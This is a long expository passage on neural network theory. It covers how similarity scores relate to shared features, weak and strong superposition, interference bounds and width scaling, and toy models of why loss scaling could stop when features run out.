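Similarity scores do not identify the features behind them. In May 2026, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy proposed a model that connects the two in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. It treats an activation vector as the usual weighted sum of feature directions, plus noise, and assumes that each input has only a few features from a long list. The model assumes universality in the sense that an input has the same features in every network, but their strengths and directions, and the noise, can differ between networks.

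The dot product of two inputs' representations then has three parts: the attributes the inputs share, interference between the directions of different attributes, and noise. If interference and noise are small, inputs that share many attributes are close together in every network. The exact distances still depend on how strongly, and in which direction, each network represents each attribute. This would explain why networks agree more on which inputs are neighbours than on how far apart they are.

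Bangachev and colleagues also offer an explanation for why wider models would actually be more alike. More dimensions let a network use directions that overlap less, which reduces interference and brings its similarities closer to the shared pattern. They present this as an alternative to the statistical artefact that Gröger and colleagues identified, although both effects could operate at once. Bangachev and colleagues report that the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders overlap less in wider models. This is fairly weak evidence for their explanation, because a fixed number of random directions would also overlap less in a wider space.

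Two other findings support the model more directly. The team found that the activations of sparse autoencoders were often more similar across models than the original representations were, and that language models and text embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The second finding fits noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word 100 times as common would have a tenth of the noise.

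If this model is right, alignment can rise without new features. Networks could start with the same full list of features and become more alike only because larger ones have less interference and train on more data. But the model is also consistent with new features, and the autoencoder evidence depends on dictionaries whose entries vary between runs.

### Networks that perform equally well with different features

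The group-theory networks of Chughtai and colleagues show the limits of convergence most clearly, because the researchers knew every feature the networks could learn. Across two architectures and seven groups, the networks used the same method but differed in which representations they learned.

For the group of 120 permutations, the team trained 50 networks that differed only in their seed. Two of the six non-trivial representations appeared most often, three others appeared less often, and none of the networks learned the sixth. The seed therefore affected which representations a network learned, but some were more likely than others. The networks learned one representation more often than another that would have given better performance for the same total size of weights.

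In principle, two networks can do the same task perfectly and still have alignment scores of 0. For example, two idealised networks could add modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours, without ever making a mistake, one using only frequency 1 and the other only frequency 2. In the first, the nearest neighbours of 10 are 9 and 11. In the second, they are 66 and 67, because doubling 10 gives 20, while doubling 66 and 67 on this clock gives 19 and 21. For the networks' representations of single numbers, the overlap of the two nearest neighbours and CKA are both 0. Real networks use several frequencies and may share some, so their scores could be higher.

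This is a counterexample to the argument from capacity, which assumes a single best representation. The transformers also learned fewer representations than the simpler networks, although they had more parameters. Because the networks differed in both size and architecture, this comparison is weak evidence about what would happen if one design were scaled up.

Huh and colleagues can reply that their argument applies only to systems that perform well on many tasks, and these networks had only one. A second task could favour one frequency over another, so that networks would no longer differ in which one they learn. Language models face many tasks, which makes large arbitrary differences between them less likely. But where several features serve all the tasks equally well, different models can still learn different ones.

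### What rising alignment implies for a ceiling

Alignment and performance have so far risen together. Huh and colleagues measured how closely language models aligned with DINOv2, a vision model, and compared this with the models' scores on two benchmarks. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose linearly with alignment. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stayed low at first and then rose steeply among the more aligned models. If performance were near a limit, scores would have levelled off as alignment increased.

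Two models can also become more alike because both are improving toward the same end point. We could infer from growing agreement that such an end point exists, but not how far away it is or whether a model of any realistic size would reach it.

Even near-perfect alignment would not show that the models had learned every useful feature. A feature that appears in one in 100,000 texts has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test set of 1,024 captions. If it did appear, it would mainly affect the neighbours of a single input, which accounts for about a thousandth of the score. Alignment tests therefore miss the rare features that larger models seem most likely to add.

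A plateau in alignment would be just as hard to interpret. A language model that improves at algebra or contract law gains knowledge that few photographs contain, so its alignment with vision models could stop rising while its performance kept improving. The limit on alignment would then come from how much information images and text share.

Rising alignment is some evidence against the literal claim that networks of every size learn the same features. If small networks represented everything that large ones do, and equally cleanly, they should be as similar to one another as large networks are. But in the comparisons of language models with vision models, the weaker models agree less. They may lack some features, or they may have the same features with more interference and noise. Alignment scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the ceiling argument depends on which is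 true.

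## What extra width does when features are packed together

A wider layer can help a network by making room for missing features or by reducing interference among the features it already has. The difference matters for where scaling stops helping, because interference may still cause errors in a network that has every feature. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a toy model to study the two effects separately, then looks for the same pattern in language models.

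### Weak and strong superposition

Liu and colleagues adapted the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress many features into a few dimensions and then try to recover them. Each input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, in which case its number is a random strength between 0 and 2. Otherwise the number is 0. The network compresses the list into m numbers and reads the features back:

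h = Wᵀx and y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Row Wᵢ of the weight matrix is the direction of feature i, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. The loss is the squared error between y and x, summed over the features and averaged over inputs. In the largest experiments, n was 10,240, m ranged from 8 to 1,024, and one feature was active on average.

Under weak superposition, the network represents only the most frequent features, with little interference. Under strong superposition, it represents all n features, and their directions overlap. (These terms are unrelated to weak and strong universality.) The team could choose between the two by changing weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights. A positive value made the network drop rare features, and a negative value pushed every direction towards length 1, so none dropped out.

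With weak superposition, nearly all the loss comes from the ignored features. If the network represents the r most frequent ones, then

L ≈ (4/3) × Σ pᵢ, summed over i > r

where 4/3 is the average squared strength of an active feature. How much extra width helps therefore depends on how common the missing features are. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1 and a very long list of features, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, a network ten times as wide still has 63% of the loss. If pᵢ is proportional to e^(−i/400), every additional 400 dimensions cut the loss to about 37% of its previous value.

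With strong superposition, the feature frequencies hardly affected how fast the loss fell with width. Liu and colleagues tried frequencies that fell exponentially, as a power law and in a straight line. The loss fell as 1/m^α, where m is the width and α was 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05 respectively, so doubling the width roughly halved the loss in all three cases.

### Why the loss falls as 1/width

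Suppose only feature j is active, with strength v. The reading for another feature i should be zero, but the overlap between their directions adds (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)v to it, so its squared error is proportional to (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)². In m dimensions, the squares of a unit vector's components along m perpendicular axes add up to 1, so they average 1/m. If the feature directions are spread evenly, their squared overlaps also average about 1/m. Doubling the width m therefore halves the squared overlaps and, with them, the loss. The ReLU and the offsets remove some of the error but do not change how it scales with m.

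The rule fails when a few features are much more common than the rest. At most about m²/2 directions can have equally small overlaps. In the trained models, frequent features had such directions, while the rarest features had much larger overlaps. When frequencies fell steeply, with α above about 1.5, the loss fell faster than 1/m, with an exponent of about 2(α − 1). Liu and colleagues observed this pattern and can explain its two extremes but have not derived it.

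### All features represented, but not all cleanly

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, studied the width at which such a network first represents everything. They used 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active in a typical input. In a narrow layer, the trained network represented some features and dropped others, although all were equally useful. Dropping a feature costs a fixed amount of error, while keeping it causes interference that shrinks as the layer widens. Beyond a critical width m*, it is therefore worth keeping every feature. For large networks, they found that

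m* ~ k·log(n/k)

where k is the average number of active features. In this case k·log(n/k) is about 265, and the formula omits a constant factor, so the critical width is in the hundreds.

Beyond the critical width, the loss kept falling roughly in inverse proportion to width. A network of width 2,000 represents exactly the same features as one of width 1,000 but has about half the loss, so networks with the same features can perform differently. In this model, extra width stops helping only at 10,000 dimensions, where every feature can have a direction perpendicular to all the others.

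We can calculate how much interference must remain at a given width. Take n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, and make a table of all n² dot products between them. The diagonal entries are all 1, so they add up to n. The table has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, which also add up to n. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when there are m eigenvalues of n/m each, giving n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves n(n − m)/m, spread over n(n − 1) pairs, so

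average squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

When n is much larger than m, this is close to 1/m. The table below shows its values for 50,000 features, roughly the number of tokens in a language model's vocabulary. The last column shows the typical error in reading a feature when 50 other features are active, relative to a feature of strength 1. It uses the interference formula of Guo and colleagues.

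| Width m | Smallest possible average squared overlap | Typical error from interference |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 12% |
| 8,192 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% |
| 25,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 4% |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0% |

Even tiny overlaps between features matter when many features are active at once. A layer of 4,096 dimensions could represent all 50,000 features, but widening it well beyond that would still reduce the error from these overlaps.

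The bound assumes that every direction has the same length, and it counts every pair of features equally. A real network can do better by giving more room to frequent features and letting features overlap if they rarely occur together. The bound limits overlap, and turning it into a limit on error requires assumptions about how the features vary and how the network recovers them, as Shi and colleagues explain in their survey. For example, the two features that shared a single dimension had the largest possible overlap, but a ReLU recovered both correctly unless both were on.

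The number of features also has little effect on interference at realistic widths. At a width of 4,096, going from 50,000 features to ten million raises the smallest possible squared overlap only from 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, but the width at which interference can vanish becomes 200 times as large. A loss curve measured at current widths would therefore look much the same for either number of features, so we can learn very little from it about how far away a ceiling might be.

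### The test on language models

Liu and colleagues then tested the 1/m prediction on open models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as one feature. This simplification sets n to the vocabulary size and makes the feature directions easy to find, because a language model's final layer has one row of weights for each token.

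Every token had a row of substantial length, although there were far more tokens than dimensions, so the models are in strong superposition by the team's definition. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were noisy and the team did not fit a line. They also measured how common each token is and found α close to 1, within the range where the toy model predicts a loss of about 1/m.

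For the loss itself, they fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

to the models' results on four collections of text. C and a were the same throughout, while L₀ could differ for each combination of model family and text. The fit gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred a value for the Chinchilla models, whose parameter count grew as m^2.52. Multiplying 2.52 by the corrected scaling exponent of 0.35 gives 0.88 ± 0.06. Language models do not use squared error as their loss, but Liu and colleagues argue that when overlaps are small, the part of the loss that depends on width is also roughly proportional to the squared overlaps.

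Both exponents are close to the prediction. Shi and colleagues object that a matching exponent does not identify the mechanism, and that measurements of the final layer don't explain the loss of the whole network. Other mechanisms could also give 1/m. Liu and colleagues mention a model in which many parameters do the same task with independent errors, so the errors average out as the network widens. They consider it relevant mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary.

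Depth complicates this further, because wider models usually have more layers too. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers, and among the larger models in the four families it grows roughly as m³, so depth must be growing about as fast as width. If the loss depended only on depth, and fell as 1/depth, these models would still appear to follow a 1/width law. A better test would vary the width at constant depth and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

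Treating tokens as features is also a big assumption. The final layer has to distinguish tokens, but the middle layers may have far more features to represent, such as the subject of a passage or the language it is in. Even if all tokens are represented, some of these features may not be.

In *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026), two of the three researchers, Liu and Gore, suggest that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current scaling laws, while architecture and data change only the coefficients, such as C. They present this broader hypothesis as something still to verify. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues found an exponent of about 1 for how loss falls with training time in a related toy model. But the "universality" in Liu and Gore's hypothesis concerns exponents, and two networks could have the same exponent without sharing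 a single feature, because the geometry depends on how many directions there are and not on what they represent.

### How clean is clean enough

Reducing interference to zero requires as many dimensions as features, but reducing it to a small fixed amount requires far fewer. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its width, even if the next layer reads them with a single linear map. If at most k features are active and each reading may be off by ε, a width of order

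k²·log(n)/ε²

is enough. With k and ε constant, doubling the width squares the number of features the layer can hold. A large k is much more expensive, because the required width grows nearly as k². Shi and colleagues note that a decoder which searches for the few active features can reduce this to a width roughly proportional to k, though a network might not be able to carry out such a search in one layer.

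This result makes it more plausible than it looks from the table that there is a limit to how much extra width can help by making features cleaner. Suppose that each of the 50,000 features is either on (1) or off (0), with 50 on at a time, and that the next layer counts any reading above 0.5 as on. If interference follows a normal distribution and overlaps are as small as possible, the next layer would misread at least one feature on about one input in 17 when the width is 4,096, and on fewer than one in ten million when it is 8,192. Widening the layer further would then do almost nothing to help the next layer read these features, even though 8,192 is only about a sixth of the dimensions needed to eliminate interference.

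In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, widening keeps helping because features have continuous strengths. If language models use features only as on/off switches, interference between those features could become too small to matter at practical widths. In real models, loss falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, which suggests that this has not happened for everything that affects the loss. But some of that decline could come from new features or better processing.

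### Representing and processing

A network must also compute with its features, and interference is only one source of its errors. Liu and colleagues suggest writing the part of the loss that depends on model size as

f(m) + g(ℓ)

where f is the loss from representing features in a layer of width m, and g is the loss from processing them in ℓ layers. Even if a model were wide enough to make f zero, adding layers could still reduce g.

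Later work found that the loss of language models also falls roughly as 1/depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) attributes this to averaging. Most layers make similar small changes to the activations, and combining more of them reduces the error, as averaging repeated measurements does. The researchers reject the idea that each extra layer handles a new level of abstraction, but concede that they cannot rule out other mechanisms. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) points out that this account does not explain why the layers are similar.

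If one part of the loss falls as 1/m and another as 1/ℓ, doubling both the width m and the depth ℓ cuts each part in half. This takes about eight times as many parameters, since the parameter count N grows roughly as m²ℓ. The reducible loss would then fall as 1/N^(1/3), and the exponent 1/3 is close to the one measured for Chinchilla. This match has the same weakness as the one for width, since other mechanisms could produce it.

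Computing new features also takes more width than storing existing ones. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute logical ANDs, outputs that are on only when two particular inputs are both on. When few features are active at a time, storing d of these outputs takes a number of dimensions proportional to log(d). Computing them takes more if the network's weights must be able to specify any ordering of the d ANDs among its outputs. For a million ANDs, distinguishing all the possible orderings takes about 18 million bits, so a single square layer with one bit per weight would need to be about 4,300 neurons wide. For a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, the required width grows at least as √(d·log d).

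This limit applies to a design that must be able to compute every ordering, and a network specialised for one task may need much less. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, studied how wide the stored vector must be for a layer of simple threshold units to compute ANDs from it. For a million on/off features with 20 active, their large-scale formulas give widths of about 3,200 to 5,400 for computing every possible pair, depending on how strictly they count errors and how they set the thresholds. But each AND has its own output unit, so computing every pair takes about 500 billion units. A network can therefore have clean features but too few units to use them fully.

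Liu and colleagues think the kind of scaling they describe is "reaching its limits" because widening models is inefficient, not because it stops working. If the number of parameters grows as m^2.52, where m is the width, doubling the width takes about 5.7 times as many parameters and removes only half of the remaining interference loss. This inefficiency would remain even if there were always more features to learn. They expect depth to matter more for models above 70 billion parameters, and suggest that training methods that encourage superposition could help smaller models match larger ones.

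### Katta's conflict between superposition and universality

In the toy models, the experimenters choose the features, so networks that represent all of them share the same features. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues that universality and superposition cannot both hold in real models. Katta assumes strong universality, at least for models with the same training data and equal performance, and treats superposition within each layer as a complete theory of how models represent features.

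Katta compares two transformers with the same number of parameters. Model B is twice as wide as model A and has a quarter as many layers. Earlier work on scaling laws found that changing a model's shape this way barely affects its loss, so the two should perform about equally well. If A has 48 layers of width 1,000 and B has 12 layers of width 2,000, both have about 48 million parameters, but A has 48,000 neurons and B has 24,000.

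If the models perform equally well, Katta reasons, they have learned the same features. Suppose that there are 480,000, divided among the layers without repeats. A then has 10,000 features per layer, or 10 per neuron, while B has 40,000 per layer, or 20 per neuron. Katta next uses a result on recovering sparse signals, which relates the number of features per neuron to how rarely each feature is active:

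n/m = 1/(p·log(1/p))

where p is the probability that a feature is active. On this formula, B's features must be rarer than A's. But how often a feature occurs depends on the data, which are the same for both models. Katta concludes that either superposition is an incomplete theory or the features are not universal.

The weakest step is the formula, because the original result gives only a minimum width, and therefore a maximum number of features per neuron. Katta treats this maximum as the actual number. For features active once in 1,000 tokens, the maximum would be about 145 per neuron, ignoring constant factors. Model A with 10 features per neuron and model B with 20 would both be well below it, so they could have the same features without contradiction. A contradiction arises only if A is already so full that B cannot fit twice as many features per neuron, and Katta gives no evidence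 that real models are that full.

The assumption that each feature appears in only one layer is also doubtful. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector, so a feature from one layer can remain available in later ones. The evidence that most layers make similar small changes fits poorly with this assumption too.

This assumption determines which model has more interference. If each feature is active once in 1,000 tokens, a layer of A with 10,000 features has about 10 active at a time, and a layer of B with 40,000 has about 40. Interference is roughly proportional to the number of active features divided by the width, so it is twice as high in B. If every layer of both models instead had the same 10,000 features, each layer would have about 10 active at a time, and B would have half as much interference as A. This would still be inconsistent with Katta's formula, because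 A would have more features per neuron than B. But if we treat the formula as a maximum, both models can have the same features as long as the narrower one has enough room.

Equal loss is also weak evidence that two models have the same features. The clock-arithmetic networks could all solve their task while using different frequencies. Even with identical features, models A and B could reach the same loss in different ways. Suppose the loss from representing features is 125/m and the loss from processing them is 1/ℓ. A has a loss of 0.125 from representation and 0.021 from processing, while B has 0.0625 and 0.083. Both totals are about 0.146, although B represents its features more cleanly and A processes them better. Liu and colleagues suggest that models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition might differ in abilities such as reasoning.

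Katta is right that a feature count based on neurons does not fit easily with a loss that depends on parameters. One solution Katta considers is a new way of compressing features that makes a layer's capacity grow with m² instead of m. The limit on computing ANDs suggests a simpler possibility, because the largest number of outputs such a layer can handle grows roughly as m²/log(m). If each layer computes its new features, the total across all layers would grow roughly with the number of parameters, and A and B would have nearly the same capacity. The limit is for a worst case, so we can't use it to count the features in a real model.

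A direct test would be to train a wide, shallow model and a narrow, deep one on the same data, with the same number of parameters, and compare features across all their layers. Each shape would also need two training runs, since dictionaries can differ even when the model's shape stays the same.

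## Models in which scaling stops when features run out

The scaling laws that researchers have fitted to language models include no size at which improvement stops. This could be because the number of features is unlimited, or because every model so far is far from learning them all. Researchers can study what would happen when features run out by using artificial data with a known number of features. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) made the data and the network simple enough to calculate the loss as well as measure it.

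### A solvable model

Each input is a list of M random numbers, which the team calls latent features. They are independent and have a mean of zero, and the variance of number I is proportional to

1/I^(1+α)

where α is positive. The early latent features vary a lot from one input to the next, and the late ones hardly vary at all. The correct answer is a weighted sum of all M numbers. The weights are random and of similar size, so on average a latent feature matters to the answer in proportion to its variance.

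The network receives only N random mixtures of the latent features. It learns one weight for each mixture from T training examples, so N is also its number of adjustable parameters. The mixtures stand in for the features of a neural network, but training does not change them. This big simplification turns training into linear regression, for which the best weights have an exact formula.

If N is smaller than M, the network can see only N directions of an M-dimensional space, and its loss comes from the variance it misses. A network that could pick the N latent features with the largest variance would miss only the tail. When M is very large, this is

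Σ 1/I^(1+α), summed over I > N, or about 1/(α·N^α)

Random mixtures have a higher loss than the best choice, but their loss falls at the same rate as N grows. For α = 1, the best choice misses a variance of about 1/N, and random mixtures miss about 2.5/N. A power law in the variances of the data therefore leads to a power law in the loss in both cases.

A shortage of examples has the same effect, because T examples can fix the weights in only T directions. If the training answers contain no errors, exchanging N and T leaves the loss unchanged. With a suitable penalty on large weights, the loss is close to

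L = L₀·[(1/N + 1/T)^α − 1/M^α]

as long as neither N nor T exceeds M. L₀ is a constant. When N and T are both far below M, the last term hardly matters, and the scarcer resource sets the loss. For example, with α = 1 and T = 1,000, raising N from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers 1/N + 1/T from 0.0020 to 0.0011, and no number of parameters can bring it below 0.0010. The loss reaches a plateau, but only because the network is short of examples.

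### What happens past the latent size

If N exceeds M but T does not, the network has access to every latent feature but has too few examples to learn all the weights. T then determines the loss, and extra parameters no longer reduce it. If T exceeds M but N does not, N determines the loss, and extra examples no longer reduce it. If both exceed M, the loss is zero.

The loss falls faster than a power law as it approaches this point, instead of leveling off. Maloney and colleagues derive a formula for the loss when a network has more parameters than it needs. If α is 1 and M is 1,000, the formula gives a drop by a factor of 8.3 between 100 and 500 examples, and by the same factor between 500 and 900. The power law alone would give factors of 5 and 1.8. By the formula, the loss is zero at 1,000 examples. Their simulations with 1,000 latent features show the same sudden drop.

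Errors in the training answers make the end of scaling less abrupt, because the network has to average them out. Once N and T both exceed M, the loss falls roughly as 1/T. This is slower than the earlier power law if α is above 1 and faster if α is below 1. In the second case, running out of features would make additional data more useful. The exponents measured for language are well below 1. But the result assumes that errors in different examples are independent, and Maloney and colleagues doubt whether this assumption suits a model that learns by predicting text.

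With or without errors, increasing the number of parameters beyond M doesn't improve performance once there is enough data. Two of these networks would stop improving at the same M even if their random mixtures shared no features.

### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, describe learning as the acquisition of separate skills. They call each one a quantum, meaning an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill that a network either has or lacks, such as a fact or an algorithm. (A quantum is a small computation and may involve several features.) They assume that a prediction problem has a definite list of quanta, that networks learn the most useful ones first, and that the frequency with which quantum k is useful follows a power law:

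p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

Suppose that each input depends on one quantum, and that learning it lowers the loss on those inputs from b to a. A network that has learned the first n quanta then has a loss of

L = a + (b − a) × Σ p_k, summed over k > n

The reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features the network has not yet learned. If there are infinitely many features, this total falls as 1/n^α, where n is the number learned.

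If every quantum takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the number of parameters N, and the loss falls as 1/N^α. The number of quanta learned grows more slowly with data. If a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn each quantum, the rarest one it can learn from D examples has a rank proportional to D^(1/(α+1)). For α = 0.5, ten times the data gives only 4.6 times as many quanta, compared with ten times as many from ten times the parameters.

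Michaud and colleagues conjecture that a larger network has all the quanta of a smaller one, plus the next ones on the list. This is a strong form of universality, but it doesn't limit what scaling can add when the list is endless.

The team created a task with 500 subtasks to check that sudden steps can produce a smooth curve. Each input names one subtask and contains 100 random bits, and the network has to determine whether the number of ones among three bits specific to that subtask is odd or even. The k-th subtask occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.4. Networks learned individual subtasks quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The results were noisier when the team varied the size of the network, and these results suggest the starting weights may influence which subtasks a network learns. That would be closer to the weak form of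 universality.

*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) points out that sudden steps can add up to any falling curve. The steps here add up to a power law because the frequencies follow one.

The evidence from language is much less clear. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss of the six smaller Pythia models they tested fell as 1/N^0.083, though the seventh and largest did not fit. If quanta explain this, their frequencies should fall with rank k as 1/k^1.083. To look for quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and calculated how a small change to each parameter would affect each prediction. They then grouped tokens that depended on the parameters in similar ways. In one group, the model was continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell with rank as 1/k^1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This agrees with the prediction, but it covers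 only common skills in a very small model, so it does not show whether rarer quanta follow the same pattern.

Most tokens also became easier to predict gradually, over several model sizes. This could be because several quanta contribute to each prediction, or because learning is not made of discrete pieces. Michaud and colleagues call the assumption that learning is discrete "probably our riskiest".

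### What the curve looks like when the list ends

The quantization model makes it easy to compare an endless supply of features with a finite one. Suppose feature i has a frequency proportional to i^(−1.5), and each feature takes the same number of parameters. The table shows the sum of i^(−1.5) over the features a network has not yet learned. Dividing these sums by about 2.6 would turn them into actual frequencies without changing their proportions.

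| Features learned | Tail, endless supply | Tail, supply of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.0063 | 0.0043 |
| 500,000 | 0.0028 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0020 | 0 |

The two columns are nearly the same at first. Between 100,000 and 500,000 features, the tail shrinks by a factor of 2.2 if the supply is endless and 5.2 if it is finite. With a finite supply, reducible loss therefore falls faster than a power law just before it stops falling. In this model, a slowdown in scaling is not a sign that features are running out.

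In practice, even the steep fall would be hard to see, because nobody can measure reducible loss directly. A model's measured loss also includes the irreducible loss, whose value researchers have to infer. The two columns differ by a constant 0.002 at every row. Suppose that the irreducible loss is exactly 1 and the supply is finite, and that each unit of tail adds one unit of loss. The measured loss is then

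1 + 2/√n − 0.002, which equals 0.998 + 2/√n

A constant plus a power law would fit this loss curve perfectly, with an irreducible loss of 0.998. The fit would hold until the network had learned the millionth feature. The loss would then stop falling at 1, and nothing earlier in the curve would show that it was about to stop.

The same problem affects a proposal by Maloney and colleagues. They wrote in 2022 that language models had shown no effects of a finite M, and suggested measuring M by fitting a formula that includes it. But in their formula for the penalised network, M appears only in the constant −L₀/M^α, which a fit cannot separate from the irreducible loss when that is also unknown. Their more exact calculation has a further term that could help close to M, but it is small.

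By a rough calculation, an observer would barely notice that the supply of features was finite. In the published formula for Chinchilla, the size exponent is 0.34 and the size term for that model is about 0.08. If Chinchilla had learned 1% of a finite supply, and the quantization model were right, the true irreducible loss would be only about 0.017 higher than the fitted one. The formula would fit just as well, even though models would stop benefiting from size at 100 times Chinchilla's parameter count.

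Real scaling curves can also bend for reasons unrelated to the supply of features. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) calculates that at finite sizes, the local slope can be steeper or shallower than the curve's eventual slope. In *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks*, Defilippis, Xu and colleagues (2025) found plateaus and changes of slope in simple networks that learn their own features. Where these occur depends on the amount of data and on weight decay.

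### When features arrive together

The finite example assumes that a network learns features one after another. Chen and colleagues studied a toy model in which this happens only without superposition. The model has 1,024 features, and the frequency of feature i is proportional to 1/i^a. The experiments vary training time t, which takes the place of size above.

With one dimension per feature, the network learns frequent features first, and the boundary between learned and unlearned features advances as t^(1/a). The loss follows a power law only while this boundary is far from both the most frequent and the least frequent feature. The paper's formula implies that once the boundary passes the least frequent feature, the loss falls exponentially, which is again faster than a power law.

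When the team squeezed the 1,024 features into 512 dimensions or fewer, the errors for all of them fell together, with no boundary between learned and unlearned features. The features' frequencies hardly affected how fast the loss fell. The network's width eventually stopped the improvement, because interference between features remained. Such a network has a rough version of every feature quite early, so it does not run out of features as the quantization model describes. Since language models appear to use superposition heavily, that model's ordered list of quanta may be a poor guide to how their gains from scaling would end.

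### Whether the supply is finite

The supply of features must be finite in a trivial sense, because a model can receive only finitely many different inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, a number with about 4,700 digits. A ceiling on features matters only if the useful ones run out at a model size that someone could build.

The frequencies must add up to 1. A power law with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite sum, so a list of features that follows one must either end or become steeper. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) notes that the main results for an infinite vocabulary concern exponents above 1, where the formulas can leave out vocabulary size. Michaud and colleagues inferred an exponent of 1.083 for Pythia, which is just high enough to allow an endless list. According to *Physics of Skill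 Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts no power-law improvement with size when the exponent is exactly 1, which clearly disagrees with observation. I would not put much weight on this condition either way, because a small error in the exponent would change whether the list can be endless.

Maloney and colleagues looked for a point where features run out in real data. They measured how the variance of small photographs, and of Wikipedia text converted to vectors, is divided among independent directions. A gap between a few large variances and many tiny ones would suggest a short list of useful features. They found a smooth power law with no gap, and it extended further when they used more images or more pixels per image. But the photographs have only 3,072 input numbers and the text vectors only 768, so this method could not have found a cutoff at a million features.

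The number of inputs does not limit the number of features either. In one test, Maloney and colleagues gave a network 784 inputs from their artificial data, and its loss stopped improving at about 784 training examples. When they used images of handwritten sevens and nines, which have 784 pixels, the loss kept falling well beyond that point. Nonlinear combinations of the pixels apparently contained additional useful information that the artificial data lacked.

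Natural data can have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that they vary in only a few independent ways, and still have very many useful features. Researchers often estimate the intrinsic dimension from how quickly the distance between neighbouring points shrinks as they collect more data. In simulations by Maloney and colleagues, this estimate depended on α and not on M, the number of features.

Rare facts are probably the clearest case of a long tail. The name of a village's first postmaster can't be inferred from other facts, so a network has to store it separately, and there is always a more obscure fact to learn. The number of facts that people have written down is finite at any time, but it is enormous and keeps growing.

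Learning a rule can instead reduce the number of things left to learn. Michaud and colleagues give the example of continuing "2534 + 7261 =". A small network might memorise a few common sums, but a network that can add does not need to memorise any of them, because one rule replaces an endless list of facts.

**Combinations.** A thousand features form about 500,000 pairs. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, each pair is present in 0.01%, so the pairs make up their own long tail. Most pairs need no new feature because the network can handle the parts separately, as with a cat and a car in the same picture. But some do, such as "red herring", which usually has nothing to do with colour or fish. I know of no estimate of how many combinations need their own feature, and the number could greatly change how many features there are to learn.

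The basic quantization model treats quanta as independent, though Michaud and colleagues say a network of dependencies between them might make more sense. A study cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It examined models saved at different points in training and found that language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. What a network can learn next may therefore depend on what it has already learned. A list of skills based on small networks could leave out many that those networks were not yet able to learn.

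### A scaling law without a list of features

These arguments mostly assume that the power law in the loss comes from how often different features occur. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta and colleagues start from two other properties of text. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as 1/n^γ, where n is the number of previous tokens, and the strength of the correlation between two tokens n positions apart falls as 1/n^β.

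In a training set of P tokens, chance produces apparent correlations of about 1/√P. A real correlation is detectable only if it is stronger than this, so the model can use text up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, most of its reducible loss comes from ignoring the text beyond it. The reducible loss then falls as

1/P^(γ/(2β))

Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These values predict a scaling exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141 ± 0.025. Both predictions agree with the scaling curves of the small transformers the team trained, although the team adjusted nothing to fit those curves.

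In this theory, more data lets a model use longer contexts. For TinyStories, ten times as much text multiplies the usable context length by about 3.7. The improvement can stop without features running out, because it ends when the usable length reaches the longest passage the model can process. Developers can raise that limit by building a model that processes longer passages.

The tests covered distances of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models can process 100,000 or more. In the Wikipedia text, the correlations already follow a different slope beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent could change at larger scales. The theory also covers only the amount of data, not the number of parameters a model needs to use longer contexts.

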